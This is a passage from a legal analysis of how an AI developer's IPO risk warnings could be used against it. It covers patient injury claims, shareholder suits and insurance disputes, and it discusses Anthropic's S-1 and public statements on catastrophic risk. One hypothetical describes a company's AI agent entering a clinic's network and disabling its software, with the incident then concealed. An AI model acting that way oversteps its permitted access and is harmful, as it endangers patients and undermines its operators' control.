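| Larkfield against its insurer | "take harmful actions independently" | The insurer, to show that Larkfield expected the harm | Larkfield thought harm was possible, not practically certain |
| Larkfield against its insurer | "may not provide sufficient coverage" | The insurer, to show that Larkfield doubted it was covered | The words can refer to the size of a loss as well as its type |

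Larkfield would have to keep its arguments consistent across the three cases. It would want the shareholders' judge to see the warning as specific and the other two judges to see it as general. These positions are compatible, because a company can describe a type of harm clearly without knowing where or when it will happen. But its opponents in each case would read its arguments in the others and quote any that overstated how specific or general the warning was.

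The S-1 would probably not decide the patients' suit. A common test of negligence, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under this test, Larkfield would be negligent for leaving out a $1 million monitoring system for the hospital's network if the system would have reduced the chance of the $60 million loss by more than 1 in 60. The S-1 contains no probabilities, so the patients would need evidence from Larkfield's own test results and expert witnesses.

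Now suppose the patients' lawyers find an internal email from before Larkfield's IPO, describing how another Larkfield agent entered a clinic's network and disabled the same kind of software. Larkfield never disclosed the incident. The patients can use the email to show that Larkfield knew about this particular danger. The shareholders can argue that the company presented an existing problem as hypothetical. The insurer can say that Larkfield concealed the incident when it applied for cover. The email would hurt Larkfield in all three cases, whereas the public warning helps it in one and hurts it only modestly in the others.

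### Whether the filing adds anything to earlier warnings

Anthropic's leaders had been describing these dangers in public for years, so plaintiffs did not need an S-1 to show that the company knew about them. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay warning of civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nolan, who did not find the filing's warnings surprising, reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Mowshowitz also thought much of the filing repeated what Anthropic had often said.

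The nonprofits' complaint supports this objection. It quotes Amodei's 25 percent estimate immediately before it quotes the S-1, and the estimate is more striking. Its introduction relies on interviews, speeches, blog posts and a research paper when it discusses Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, so the plaintiffs could evidently have sued Anthropic on the same kind of material.

Rule 801(d)(2) would also let plaintiffs use many of these earlier statements, including those by Amodei, who speaks for the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed in September with a former colleague's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A court could treat that as Anthropic's statement too, because Hubinger was an employee speaking about a matter within the scope of the job. The former colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned before posting the warning, according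 to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The rule covers employees' statements only if they were made during their employment, so plaintiffs would probably have to call Coxon as a witness.

The S-1 still adds to plaintiffs' evidence. Anthropic could tell a jury that an essay was speculative or that an employee was expressing a personal view. It would have more trouble distancing itself from the S-1, which its lawyers reviewed and its chief executive signed, knowing that investors could sue over mistakes. The insurance warning also adds a commercial judgment to the philosophical and scientific ones, and the nonprofits quoted it two days after Anthropic filed the amendment.

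In shareholder suits, the S-1 matters far more than any essay, because Section 11 applies only to what a registration statement contains or leaves out. Earlier statements are useful for comparison with the filing. Before the public filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, a current head of alignment research would have publicly contradicted it, which might be worse for the company than a blunt warning.

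Mowshowitz's criticism that Anthropic played down the danger would be hard to turn into a successful lawsuit. Hubinger's views were already public, Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledged concerns "within our organization", and reasonable people disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. Shareholders would therefore have a stronger case if they found undisclosed test results than if they argued that Anthropic should have worded its warnings more strongly.

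### Whether using the filing in court penalises candour

If lawyers cite Anthropic's warnings against it in a complaint, other companies may write weaker ones. How to write such warnings was still unsettled in February 2026, when *AI* (2026), on the securities-law blog TheCorporateCounsel.net, raised the question of whether risk factors should warn of a "Judgment Day" like the one in the Terminator films.

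But a company selling shares can also lose money by leaving a warning out. Suppose a blunt warning raises a developer's chance of losing a $500 million injury suit from 20 to 22 percent, while omitting it raises the chance of a $1.7 billion shareholder settlement from 5 to 10 percent. The expected cost is $10 million with the warning and $85 million without it. These probabilities are invented, but disclosure is probably cheaper in practice too, since the warning helps an injured person only a little and its absence could be the main issue in a shareholder suit. The *Alphabet* ruling also favours disclosure, because a company can avoid the problem by admitting what has already happened.

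Litigation risk affects voluntary disclosures differently. A private AI developer that releases a detailed report on its model's failures gives plaintiffs better evidence than any risk factor would, and gets no protection from shareholder suits in return. Lawsuits could discourage reports like Anthropic's September assessment. Other developers can learn from the details in such reports, so losing them would matter more than having slightly less descriptive risk language in a prospectus.

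Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when companies were afraid to discuss whether their computers would fail at the start of 2000. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act generally prevented plaintiffs from using a company's disclosures about its readiness as proof that those disclosures were true. In suits under the securities laws, the protection did not cover documents filed with the SEC.

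A similar law for AI incident reports could encourage developers to publish them without changing investors' right to sue over an S-1. It would make some injury claims harder to prove. But if the law protected only the published report, injured people could still demand the developer's logs, test results and emails, which they would need anyway to show what caused the harm.
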